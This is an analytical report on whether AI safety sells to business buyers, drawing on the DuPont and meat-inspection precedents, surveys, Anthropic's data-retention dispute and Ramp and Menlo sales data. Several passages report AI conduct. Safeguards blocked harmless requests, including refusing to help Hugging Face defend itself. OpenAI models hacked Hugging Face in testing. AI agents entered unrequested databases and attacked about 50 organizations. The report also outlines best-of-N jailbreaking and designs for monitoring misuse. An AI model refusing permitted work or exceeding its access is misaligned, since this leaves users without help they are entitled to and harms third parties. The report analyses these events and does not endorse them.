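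In September 1986, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont changed its position and supported international limits on CFCs. Its own scientists had concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. One of them, along with the director of the industry's lobbying group, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), DuPont's change split an industry that had been united.

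Maxwell and Briscoe argued that DuPont also expected to make money. It could hope to sell substitutes at five to ten times the price of CFCs, in a market that only a few companies had the skill and capital to enter. That market would exist only if governments restricted the cheaper product. An international treaty would also bind European producers, which the American ban on CFC sprays had not covered.

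Historians disagree about how much the substitutes mattered. In Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, rejected the popular account that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough and wanted a treaty to defeat its European rivals. He said that DuPont told the government in 1986, as it had in 1979, that substitutes would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need years of research. The industry had offered to accept something like a freeze on emissions. It objected loudly when negotiators moved towards the 50% cut adopted in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the important technical advances came only afterwards.

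In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) tested the two explanations by comparing the number of American patents that mentioned any of 14 likely substitutes with the number on other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Patents on the substitutes were few and flat before 1987, then rose by about 400% because of the treaty, or by 135% under a second method. The number climbed gradually over several years, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty was signed.

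Dialogue Earth points out that DuPont patented a way of making one leading substitute in 1980. This does not contradict Dugoua's finding, because making a chemical in a laboratory is much easier than producing it cheaply in a factory. Her evidence counts heavily against a secret breakthrough, but it is compatible with Maxwell and Briscoe's more modest claim that DuPont expected to be better than others at developing substitutes. Fear of harsher American rules probably explains the timing best, since DuPont asked for a mild limit and preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the government wanted 10. The prospect of profit made the change easier to accept, and it became more important once the treaty had created a market for substitutes. In March 1988, within a week of new evidence of ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. By 1991 it was urging the government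 to speed up the phase-out.

DuPont's experience is an exception to the rule that a company gains little from a standard well above its current practice. A company can profit from such a standard if it expects to adapt more cheaply than its rivals. An AI developer might support a law requiring safety techniques that nobody has perfected yet for the same reason, even if its current models are no safer than anyone else's.

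DuPont gained less from supporting regulation than it had hoped, partly because its support for the first law gave it no control over later ones. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes because they too harmed the ozone layer. Electronics companies, which had been among DuPont's most profitable CFC customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them.

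### Meatpackers and federal inspection

American meatpackers' foreign buyers wanted government assurance that the meat was safe. In the 1880s several European governments banned American meat, citing disease. In 1890 Congress responded by requiring inspection of meat for export, as the libertarian Mises Wire recounts. The Europeans kept their bans because nobody was inspecting the live animals, and in March 1891 Congress made those inspections compulsory too.

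Packers could not have reopened these markets by vouching for their own meat. Federal inspection had a commercial value that no company could create alone, and an audit law might similarly help an AI developer whose customers can't verify its promises. But every packer that passed inspection could get the certificate, so it restored trust in American meat without favoring the most careful firm.

The big Chicago packers, known as the Beef Trust, were one of several groups behind the 1891 meat inspection law, and perhaps not the main one. Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, traced the law partly to the packers' opponents. Local slaughterhouses were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago, and farmers feared the packers' power over cattle prices. A reputation for selling unsafe meat would have hurt the packers and helped both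 groups.

The better-known Meat Inspection Act of 1906 followed Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which described filthy conditions in Chicago's slaughterhouses. Patrick Newman, an economist and a fellow of the Mises Institute, argues that in both 1891 and 1906 the packers were mostly on the defensive. They lobbied to turn hostile proposals into laws that suited them, with public subsidies for inspection, and smaller firms suffered as the industry consolidated. Newman is a critic of regulation, but his account doesn't support the claim that large packers demanded the law to crush small ones. They gained their cost advantage by reshaping a law that others had started. Demand from export buyers explains the 1891 law better than the 1906 one, which owed more to a scandal at home.

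### How AI differs

AI changes much faster than any of these products. INPO could inspect a site every two years because nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs. The oil spill commission doubted that oil companies could copy INPO exactly, since the companies keep moving to new locations and technologies and may not want competitors to see their methods. AI developers face the same problems to a greater degree. They often replace their best models within months, so an inspection every two years would miss most of them. This speed also makes a bet like DuPont's riskier. The Montreal Protocol gave companies about a decade to reach the 50% cut, whereas an AI developer with a lead in some safety technique may lose it before Congress finishes writing the law.

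Safety is also harder to measure in AI. Governments could count tons of CFCs, and INPO could count emergency shutdowns. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few publish such detailed figures. No comparable figure exists for protection against an AI catastrophe. A developer can report how often a model refused dangerous requests in a test, but that rate doesn't measure how likely a disaster is.

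The small number of frontier developers should make agreement easier. CFC production was similarly concentrated, and after the treaty 13 producers, later 17, pooled their tests of whether substitutes were toxic or harmed the environment. Falkner noted that they could do this because they did not compete on testing. AI developers could share tests for weapons misuse on the same basis. Helping a weak competitor would probably be harder. The utilities in INPO lent one another experts when regulation still limited competition between them, but an AI developer that sent its best safety engineers to a struggling rival would be helping a company that competes for its customers.

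Because there are so few developers, even one that stays outside an agreement can undermine it. The Montreal Protocol addressed this by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined. An American law on frontier AI could similarly require foreign developers to meet its standards before selling in the United States, but it couldn't stop them from winning customers in other countries.

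## What business buyers say and what they ask for

Surveys show that business buyers care a lot about product trust, but offer little evidence about whether they care about safety from catastrophic risks. A better test came in June 2026, when Anthropic imposed a safeguard designed partly to protect third parties. Many customers objected, and within three months the company had redesigned the safeguard with their help.

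### What surveys measure

In July 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 3,003 American managers who influence their employers' business decisions. Its report, *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), names no outside sponsor. The sample included 500 people at companies with at least 5,000 employees, 500 at companies with 1,000 to 4,999, and 2,003 at companies of any size. The managers rated how important each of 12 factors was "when deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms."

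At the largest companies, 78% of respondents called the accuracy and quality of outputs very important. Security and the handling of private data came next at 75%, followed by legal and compliance demands at 73%. The margin of error was four points, so these three are practically tied. Total cost came eighth, at only 52%, and it came last at companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees.

Managers at the largest companies that had changed their AI tools in the past year gave similar reasons. Better quality was a major reason for 49% of them; security, privacy or data governance for 48%; and lower cost for 22%. This is somewhat stronger evidence because it concerns changes companies actually made. But managers may be more willing to cite security than cost to a pollster because it sounds more respectable.

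These answers support the first step of the familiar argument, but only for product trust. A buyer could rate security as very important and have no opinion on whether the developer tests its models' ability to help someone make biological weapons.

Morning Consult also didn't ask managers to trade one factor against another, so a manager could rate every factor very important. A choice experiment would be more informative. Researchers would show buyers pairs of AI models that differ in price, accuracy and, say, testing against weapons misuse, then work out from the choices how much buyers would pay for the testing.

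Answers about trust depend heavily on how the question is worded. SAS, which sells AI software, reported in *Study: Trust in GenAI surges globally* that 78% of organizations claimed to fully trust AI, but only 40% had invested in making their systems demonstrably trustworthy. The Ethical Tech Project's *Ethical Tech is Good for Business* quotes a Harvard Business Review study in which 6% of companies fully trusted AI agents to run their core business processes alone. These results can both be true because a company may trust AI as a tool but not trust it to act unsupervised.

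The Ethical Tech Project, which promotes responsible technology, concluded that safety is "a competitive advantage," but its own sources only partly support this. In the Harvard Business Review study, security and privacy were the largest worries. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, attributed Claude's growth among businesses to its coding performance and control features.

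### How buyers see the developers

A second Morning Consult study, published in several parts, covers small and medium-sized businesses. *Enterprise AI for SMBs* compares eight brands on 18 reasons for buying AI, such as "Trustworthy AI" and "Audit-Ready Governance." A brand gets a positive score when buyers link it to a reason more often than its general prominence would predict. More buyers may therefore trust a well-known brand with a negative score on "Trustworthy AI" than an obscure brand with a positive one.

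*Anthropic's Enterprise AI Advantage* (Pink), *OpenAI in the SMB Market* (Pink) and *Google's Enterprise AI Advantage* (Morning Consult) each cover one of the developers. The three developers' scores among business managers, as opposed to IT managers, include the following.

| Reason for buying | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | −1 | +6 | +3 |
| Audit-Ready Governance | +6 | −5 | −4 |
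| Enterprise-Grade Reliability | +3 | −5 | −1 |
| Measurable Value Realization | −7 | 0 | −4 |

About 45% of buyers cited trustworthiness, the most common of the 18 reasons, and Google had the largest advantage on it. Morning Consult thought people trusted Google because they already used its products. Anthropic did well on governance and reliability, which suggests that buyers who know the company expect it to pass an audit. But half the respondents had never used Anthropic's tools, and the company came to mind in fewer buying situations than any other brand in the study, including Meta and xAI.

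So Anthropic's reputation for safety had not turned into a general reputation for trustworthiness among smaller businesses. The study is weak evidence about larger ones because it did not cover big banks or hospitals. Its write-ups also omit the number of respondents and the survey dates, so small differences between scores mean little.

### What purchasing reviews check

Before a large company buys software, its security, legal and compliance staff usually review the seller. They often start with security certificates. Pink advised OpenAI to promote two, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which both involve an outside auditor checking how a company protects information. The staff then review the contract, including who may see the buyer's data and who pays if something goes wrong.

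*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the technology advisory firm Forrester, recommends asking sellers exactly which AI models their products use, where data goes and what guardrails apply. It also recommends contract terms on data handling, logging and retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) adds more detailed questions, such as who controls the encryption keys and which countries' authorities could access the stored data.

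Of the two sources, Forrester's advice on guardrails comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. Forrester wanted contracts to include safety obligations, and it objected that Anthropic alone decides how sensitive its guardrails are, which leaves buyers dependent on a control they don't operate. Neither source advised buyers to ask how a developer tests for weapons misuse or loss of control. Liability terms are unlikely to fill this gap, since they divide losses between the buyer and the seller and leave out other victims.

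Anthropic's sales material also presents safety as a benefit to the buyer. *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, a brochure from the time of its Claude 3.5 models, describes research on deceptive AI and the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and promises customers fewer public-relations crises, less downtime and a lower chance of fines. Don Permezel of the banking software company nCino recalled in it that one of his team's first questions to AI providers was about their "trust and security policy." He thought Anthropic was ahead, and said its model's performance then impressed him too. This is evidence that a safety policy can help win a customer, though Anthropic chose which customers to quote.

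A good security record may be more of an entry requirement than a selling point. When Morning Consult asked small and medium-sized businesses what had stopped them from adopting a particular AI tool, only 8.5% mentioned a seller that couldn't pass a security review, compared with about 22% who mentioned contract terms and about 27% who mentioned opaque pricing. If most sellers pass the review, a developer gains little by passing it more comfortably than the others.

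### The dispute over stored data

Many businesses buy AI under zero data retention, a contract term that bars the provider from storing their prompts or outputs. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew that option for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5, which is on general sale, has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company or its cloud partners would keep all prompts and outputs from both models for 30 days. The change affected only organizations with zero data retention, because Anthropic already stored other customers' conversations.

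Anthropic wanted the data because some attacks can be detected only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. A safeguard that checks each request and then discards it may block most of them without detecting that they are part of one attack. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect.

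Stored data can also protect the customer who sent it. A thief with a stolen password looks like a legitimate user until software compares the thief's activity with the account's normal activity. The June rule therefore supported customers' trust in the product as well as benefiting outsiders, but only customers lost privacy because of it.

Their objections were mostly about confidentiality. Forrester pointed out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements companies had negotiated, and that they could opt out only by avoiding the new models. Banks, law firms and drug companies often work under rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents. A company that lets another party hold its data may also have to notify its customers and rewrite its contracts with them.

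A provider can't lose or hand over data it never kept. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a court order that required OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including ones users had deleted, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI said the order didn't affect zero-retention customers because it had never stored their data.

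Anthropic tried to limit the intrusion. Only a small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation, and only if Anthropic's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Reviewers couldn't copy or download anything, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they opened a conversation. But the DeepLearning.AI analysis noted that Anthropic decided what to flag and could keep flagged content for up to two years.

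Some customers limited their use of Fable 5 or declined to use it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported two days after the launch that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the policy. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. According to DeepLearning.AI's analysis, which gives no number, many businesses also declined to use the model.

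Anthropic had written in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)." It still called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

In this case, a developer may want a law because it could lose customers by being cautious alone. If every developer had to store the same data, customers could not avoid the requirement by switching.

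Competitors did not follow. On 19 August OpenAI published *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which promised that eligible customers could keep zero retention. OpenAI wrote that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, which conflicted with many organizations' obligations. However, in its developer documentation, OpenAI still reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

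Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, predicted that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue," according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Anthropic did change course, but whether revenue was the reason is harder to establish, because the company was also working on a technical solution and hasn't said how many sales it lost because of the rule. It also made Fable 5.1, the next version, about 25% cheaper for typical workloads, so any rise in sales after the launch could come from the rule change, the lower price or a better model.

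### Monitoring data that the customer keeps

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September 2026. The company's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes work with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. One partner was a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

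The system moves stored prompts and outputs into the customer's own cloud account, where the customer can encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's software still scans a rolling window of this data for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen passwords. It sends any alert to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers who use their own storage pay their cloud provider for it.

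OpenAI's version, called Private Safety Processing, works similarly. The main difference in the companies' descriptions concerns alerts.

| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data is | With Anthropic or its cloud partner | In the customer's cloud account | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys |
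| Who can read flagged content | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, while OpenAI learns only its type and severity |

Customers seem to have accepted monitoring once they controlled the data. Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, said the bank had helped shape the safeguards "because our industry needs them," according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The praise comes from Anthropic's own announcement, which was unlikely to include critics, but most of the customers quoted there praised their control over their data. Anthropic also reported that companies already monitor employees for misconduct and wanted help monitoring AI agents.

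By late November the system was in public beta. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that each alert contains neither prompts nor responses and can feed into security teams' existing software. An alert may concern a human attacker or an AI agent, such as one that exploits a software flaw to enter a database its user never asked it to open. Pogorelec also described a case from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent attacking about 50 organizations delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

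How much protection outsiders lost depends on which earlier policy the new system is compared with. Before June, the safeguards for zero-retention customers examined only one request at a time, so the new system adds monitoring. The June rule, however, let Anthropic employees read a suspicious exchange, and the new system does not. A bank has less reason to report its own employee for using the model against someone else than to act on a stolen password. But large regulated companies seem unlikely to plan such attacks, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company's real-time checks and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic.

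The transition left a larger gap because Anthropic made an exception for the customers with the most bargaining power. Although it had called retention essential in August, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and later versions for their own internal business with zero data retention until the new system was ready for them. It kept the right to withdraw this arrangement, and in November 30-day storage was still the default for everyone else. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted that the June policy still applied to non-enterprise subscribers.

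Nobody outside the companies can yet judge how well either system works. DeepLearning.AI's analysis pointed out in late summer that software has to unlock data in order to scan it, so a promise that employees can't see the data doesn't mean the provider's systems can't. At the time, neither developer had published an independent audit of its design or the exact criteria for calling an activity unsafe.

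### Safeguards that interrupt legitimate work

Customers also complained about safeguards that blocked harmless requests. Fable 5's safeguards could pass questions that touched on hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Forrester, and admitted that it had tuned the safeguards so cautiously that they caught some harmless questions.

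One restriction was initially invisible to users. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, the products its rivals make. After complaints, Anthropic agreed to make the limit visible and apologized for "the wrong tradeoff," but warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the system. A hidden safeguard is especially bad for product trust because a buyer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the developer held it back.

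Anthropic then reduced the interruptions. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reported about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology questions in its tests. Users would notice the difference mostly on everyday matters such as understanding symptoms or lab results. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with the launch of Fable 5.1, and linked the changes to customers' concerns about refusals.

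A safeguard can intervene less often without weakening protection, for example by no longer interrupting people who ask about their blood tests. Judging whether outsiders are less safe also requires knowing how many dangerous requests the new safeguards miss. Customers complain when a model refuses a harmless request, but they never see the dangerous requests that safeguards miss from strangers' accounts. Customer feedback therefore pushes a developer towards fewer refusals, even when the cautious setting is the right one.

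Excessive caution can also do harm. In July, OpenAI models being tested hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but the models refused to help, so it turned to an open Chinese model. The safeguard against hacking hindered the victim and lost Anthropic a user, without stopping the attacker.

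OpenAI accepted a similar risk with its next model, Astra, which it judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. On the day Anthropic announced its new safeguards, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that extra checks could "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work." The checks might interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex might have to review a paused action, while a task sent through OpenAI's programming interface would stop.

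This caution had a commercial cost. Forlini reported that OpenAI regarded defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, but the company initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also trained the model to refuse more requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended and promised to adjust them.

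Neither developer was consistently stricter that summer, so a buyer who wanted the more cautious supplier would have had trouble choosing between them. Anthropic asked more of its customers on data storage, and OpenAI offered those customers an easier alternative. Two weeks later, OpenAI was warning customers about interruptions while Anthropic was advertising fewer interruptions.

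## Sales and market-share data

Sales figures are in one way better evidence than what managers tell pollsters, because a company that pays for a model has made a real choice. Anthropic's sales to businesses have grown enormously, but that growth follows the quality of its models, especially at writing software, more closely than its reputation for safety. People who believe that safety sells often cite Anthropic's growth, but developers with weaker reputations for safety have grown too.

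### The Menlo Ventures surveys

The most quoted figures come from Menlo Ventures, one of Anthropic's investors. In July 2025, the firm estimated that Anthropic had 32% of enterprise use of AI models, ahead of OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20% (Menlo Ventures, 2025). That December, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated in Menlo's *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending on models, against 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google.

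The first figure measures use and the second measures spending, so the rise from 32% to 40% isn't all growth. Menlo based the first on a survey of 150 technical decision-makers, who reported what share of their AI workloads ran on each model, and weighted the answers by the size of each company's operation. It based the second on a survey of about 500 American decision-makers, using published financial results to convert shares of workloads into approximate spending. A developer with expensive models will have a larger share of spending than of use. Both figures cover models that companies build into their own software and exclude ordinary staff subscriptions to ChatGPT.

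Even a random poll of 150 people would have a margin of error of seven or eight points on a figure of 32%, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is about that size. Small samples can give unstable results, as in VentureBeat's monthly survey of AI buyers. Marshall (2026) reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that Microsoft led the survey as companies' main platform for AI agents in the spring, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August.

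OpenAI disputes Menlo's figures, and another investment firm, a16z, reached nearly the opposite result. Its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. Of the chief information officers a16z surveyed, 78% had OpenAI's models in production and 44% had Anthropic's. a16z has invested in OpenAI, so neither firm is neutral. The two firms also surveyed different groups. Menlo's July sample included startups that build AI applications, a group in which coding companies that rely on Claude are prominent.

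Of Menlo's surveys, the one from 2024 has the best evidence that safety helped sales. Anthropic's share doubled from 12% to 24% as some companies moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best model available, according to a passage that Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted on his blog. Asked why they changed models, companies cited security and safety most often (46%), followed by price (44%) and performance (42%). Those three are nearly tied, though, and a buyer worried about leaked files would have chosen the same answer as one worried about biological weapons. A year later Menlo concluded that "performance drives decisions."

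### Counting payments

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, has a more independent measure because it counts how many of its American business customers pay each developer. It analyzed more than 70,000 companies, according to *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026). The figures below come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*; Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026); *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (方, 2026); and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) by Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist.

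| Share of Ramp's business customers paying | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | not given |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | not given |
| July 2026 | 43.5% | 39.7% | 4.0% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | 6.3% |

Anthropic's share tripled in a year, but the timing of that growth is less certain. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) puts the share at 41% in May, almost seven points higher than in April, and a change in Ramp's data or method may explain part of that jump.

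In late 2025, Ramp found more than twice as many businesses paying OpenAI as paying Anthropic, while Menlo put Anthropic ahead in spending. Both can be right, because Ramp counts a company with one subscription the same as a company that spends millions. Kharazian calculated that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The choices of a small group of technical buyers therefore determine which developer leads in revenue.

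Many companies buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have not rejected either as unsafe. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian reports that 16% of businesses paid both developers in early 2026, twice the share of a year before. By October the overlap must have been at least 28%, since the two developers' shares add up to 85.4% and only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI.

### What Anthropic reported

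Anthropic first reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). Its amended S-1 of 2 November gave the figure as $16.956 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) compared this with $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier.

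The filing also gave a net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure generally compares what customers pay now with what the same customers paid a year ago, so a group that spent $1 million a year ago would now spend about $9 million. Anthropic's total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from existing customers using Claude more, rather than from new customers choosing Anthropic over a rival.

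A customer can spend more without changing its opinion of the supplier. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, customers who pay by usage supplied 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. An AI agent may call the model many times while it edits files and runs tests, so a customer that moves from chatting to agents can multiply its bill without adding employees. Giving agents this work does require trust, but mostly trust that they will do it correctly.

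The 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous 12 months supplied 74% of its revenue in that period, and about 250 of them each spent more than $10 million. The top five customers supplied about 21% of third-quarter revenue, an average of about 4% each. If one of them moved its work to another developer, Anthropic's growth could drop noticeably even if other buyers' views had not changed.

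According to Anthropic's S-1, model versions released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. This suggests a developer's reputation does little to keep an old model selling. But it doesn't show that customers would leave if a rival did better, because loyal customers also upgrade. In Menlo's July 2025 survey, 66% of respondents had moved to a newer model from the same developer during the past year, 23% hadn't changed models and 11% had changed developers. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted its Sonnet version, while the share using Sonnet 3.5 fell from 83% to 16%.

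The filing also shows a direct cost of safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reported that the flagged customers had broken the company's usage policies or commercial terms, and that stricter enforcement could slow growth. These customers brought in roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months. Some may have broken only the commercial terms, so the revenue at stake for safety may be smaller.

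### Other explanations for Anthropic's growth

Coding ability best explains when Anthropic's market share rose. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* describes the company as a rival to OpenAI, founded in 2021 to focus on safety and enterprise customers. Yet by Menlo's estimate it had only 12% of the enterprise market in 2023. Its share rose sharply after June 2024, when the company released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming. Anthropic's reputation for safety was already several years old by then, so it can't easily account for the sudden change.

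Menlo estimated Anthropic's share of the coding market at 42% in mid-2025 and 54% in December, compared with 21% for OpenAI both times. Tully and colleagues attributed Anthropic's rise to its lead in coding, though as investors they might have preferred to credit an advantage that is harder to copy. Payment data also indicate that most AI spending goes to coding. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

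Coding tools also keep customers for reasons other than trust. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argued that companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so deeply into the systems they use to test and release software that swapping the model wouldn't displace it. PitchBook expected a lead on benchmarks to lose half its value within six to 12 months, but switching costs to last longer. High retention could therefore reflect the difficulty of switching rather than trust.

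Distribution probably helped Claude's sales too. A company that already uses one of the three big clouds can buy Claude under a contract its lawyers have approved. Consulting firms have also spread it, and Deloitte has made it available to more than 470,000 employees. A cautious bank may find Claude easier to adopt because it trusts Amazon, in which case part of what looks like trust in Anthropic is trust in Amazon. Comparing Claude's sales to a cloud's customers before and after that cloud began offering it would give some idea of how much distribution matters, but nobody has published such a comparison.

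A low price can't explain the growth, because Claude isn't cheap. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends and $50 per million that the customer gets back. *State of AI* (2026) analyzed 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. It found that usage fell little as prices rose, and suggested that users pay more for a model that is much better "or has a trust advantage." Klein and Leffler's theory predicts that a trusted seller can charge a premium, but a premium for better code would look the same in the study's data. OpenRouter is also one of Menlo's investments.

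Anthropic's focus on business customers is harder to separate from trust, since that focus is why some buyers trust the company. When OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign promising that Claude would have none. Sacra called this differentiation on trust. The campaign may well have worked, but it concerned how a chatbot makes money, which is unrelated to weapons misuse or loss of control.

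### When rivals improved and customers objected to the cost

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released stronger models and cut its prices. 方 reported that by mid-August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 23% of Ramp customers' spending on language models, while Anthropic's Fable 5 had 11.4%. Marshall reported that in the week of 7 September, spending on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter overtook spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. OpenAI's new model, Astra, passed Fable in Ramp's data the same month. Marshall cautioned that neither source covers the typical large enterprise, which often buys through a cloud or a negotiated contract.

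The share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic rose slightly between July and October. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, pointed out that it had grown by 144% the quarter before. Companies seem to have kept their accounts with Anthropic and sent more of their new work to OpenAI.

Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown to models that were weaker than the competition. He cited three unpopular versions of Claude Opus, the quality of Astra, and the data-retention rule for Fable. These all happened at about the same time, so we can't tell from the revenue figures how much each contributed. If the retention rule did contribute, a safety measure reduced sales. OpenAI gained in the same summer that its models hacked Hugging Face, which is hard to explain if spending follows reputations for safety.

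Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes story that Sacra cites. This move wasn't about quality, since Spellbook had reason to worry about buying from a competitor however safe the model was.

Customers had also begun to object to their bills. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) argued that Anthropic was more exposed to this backlash than other developers because it depended on businesses. According to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Uber's technology chief had announced that Uber had already used up its AI budget for 2026. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* noted that some organizations had cut back on Claude Code because of its cost.

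Anthropic responded partly by charging less. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. A company whose customers stay because they trust it should need to do this less, though even a trusted seller has to respond when a rival cuts its prices. None of these sources compares Claude's price with that of an equally capable model from a less trusted developer, so they can't show whether customers pay a premium for trust.

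Product trust doesn't fully explain the spring figures either. In the same article that announced Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, Ramp warned that Claude had got worse and that users were having frequent outages. Businesses kept signing up as the product became less dependable, presumably because it was still the best at the work they needed.

### Developers with weaker reputations for safety

Few companies would choose xAI for its safety record, since its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages in 2025. But in October the share of Ramp's businesses paying xAI rose by 2.2 percentage points, twice Anthropic's gain, while OpenAI's share stayed flat. Kharazian called xAI the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data set and credited its coding tools, a popular agent and its large supply of computing power. At 6.3%, xAI's share is still smaller than either rival's, and it may be winning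 customers who never cared about safety. Still, its growth shows that a developer can enter this market without a good reputation.

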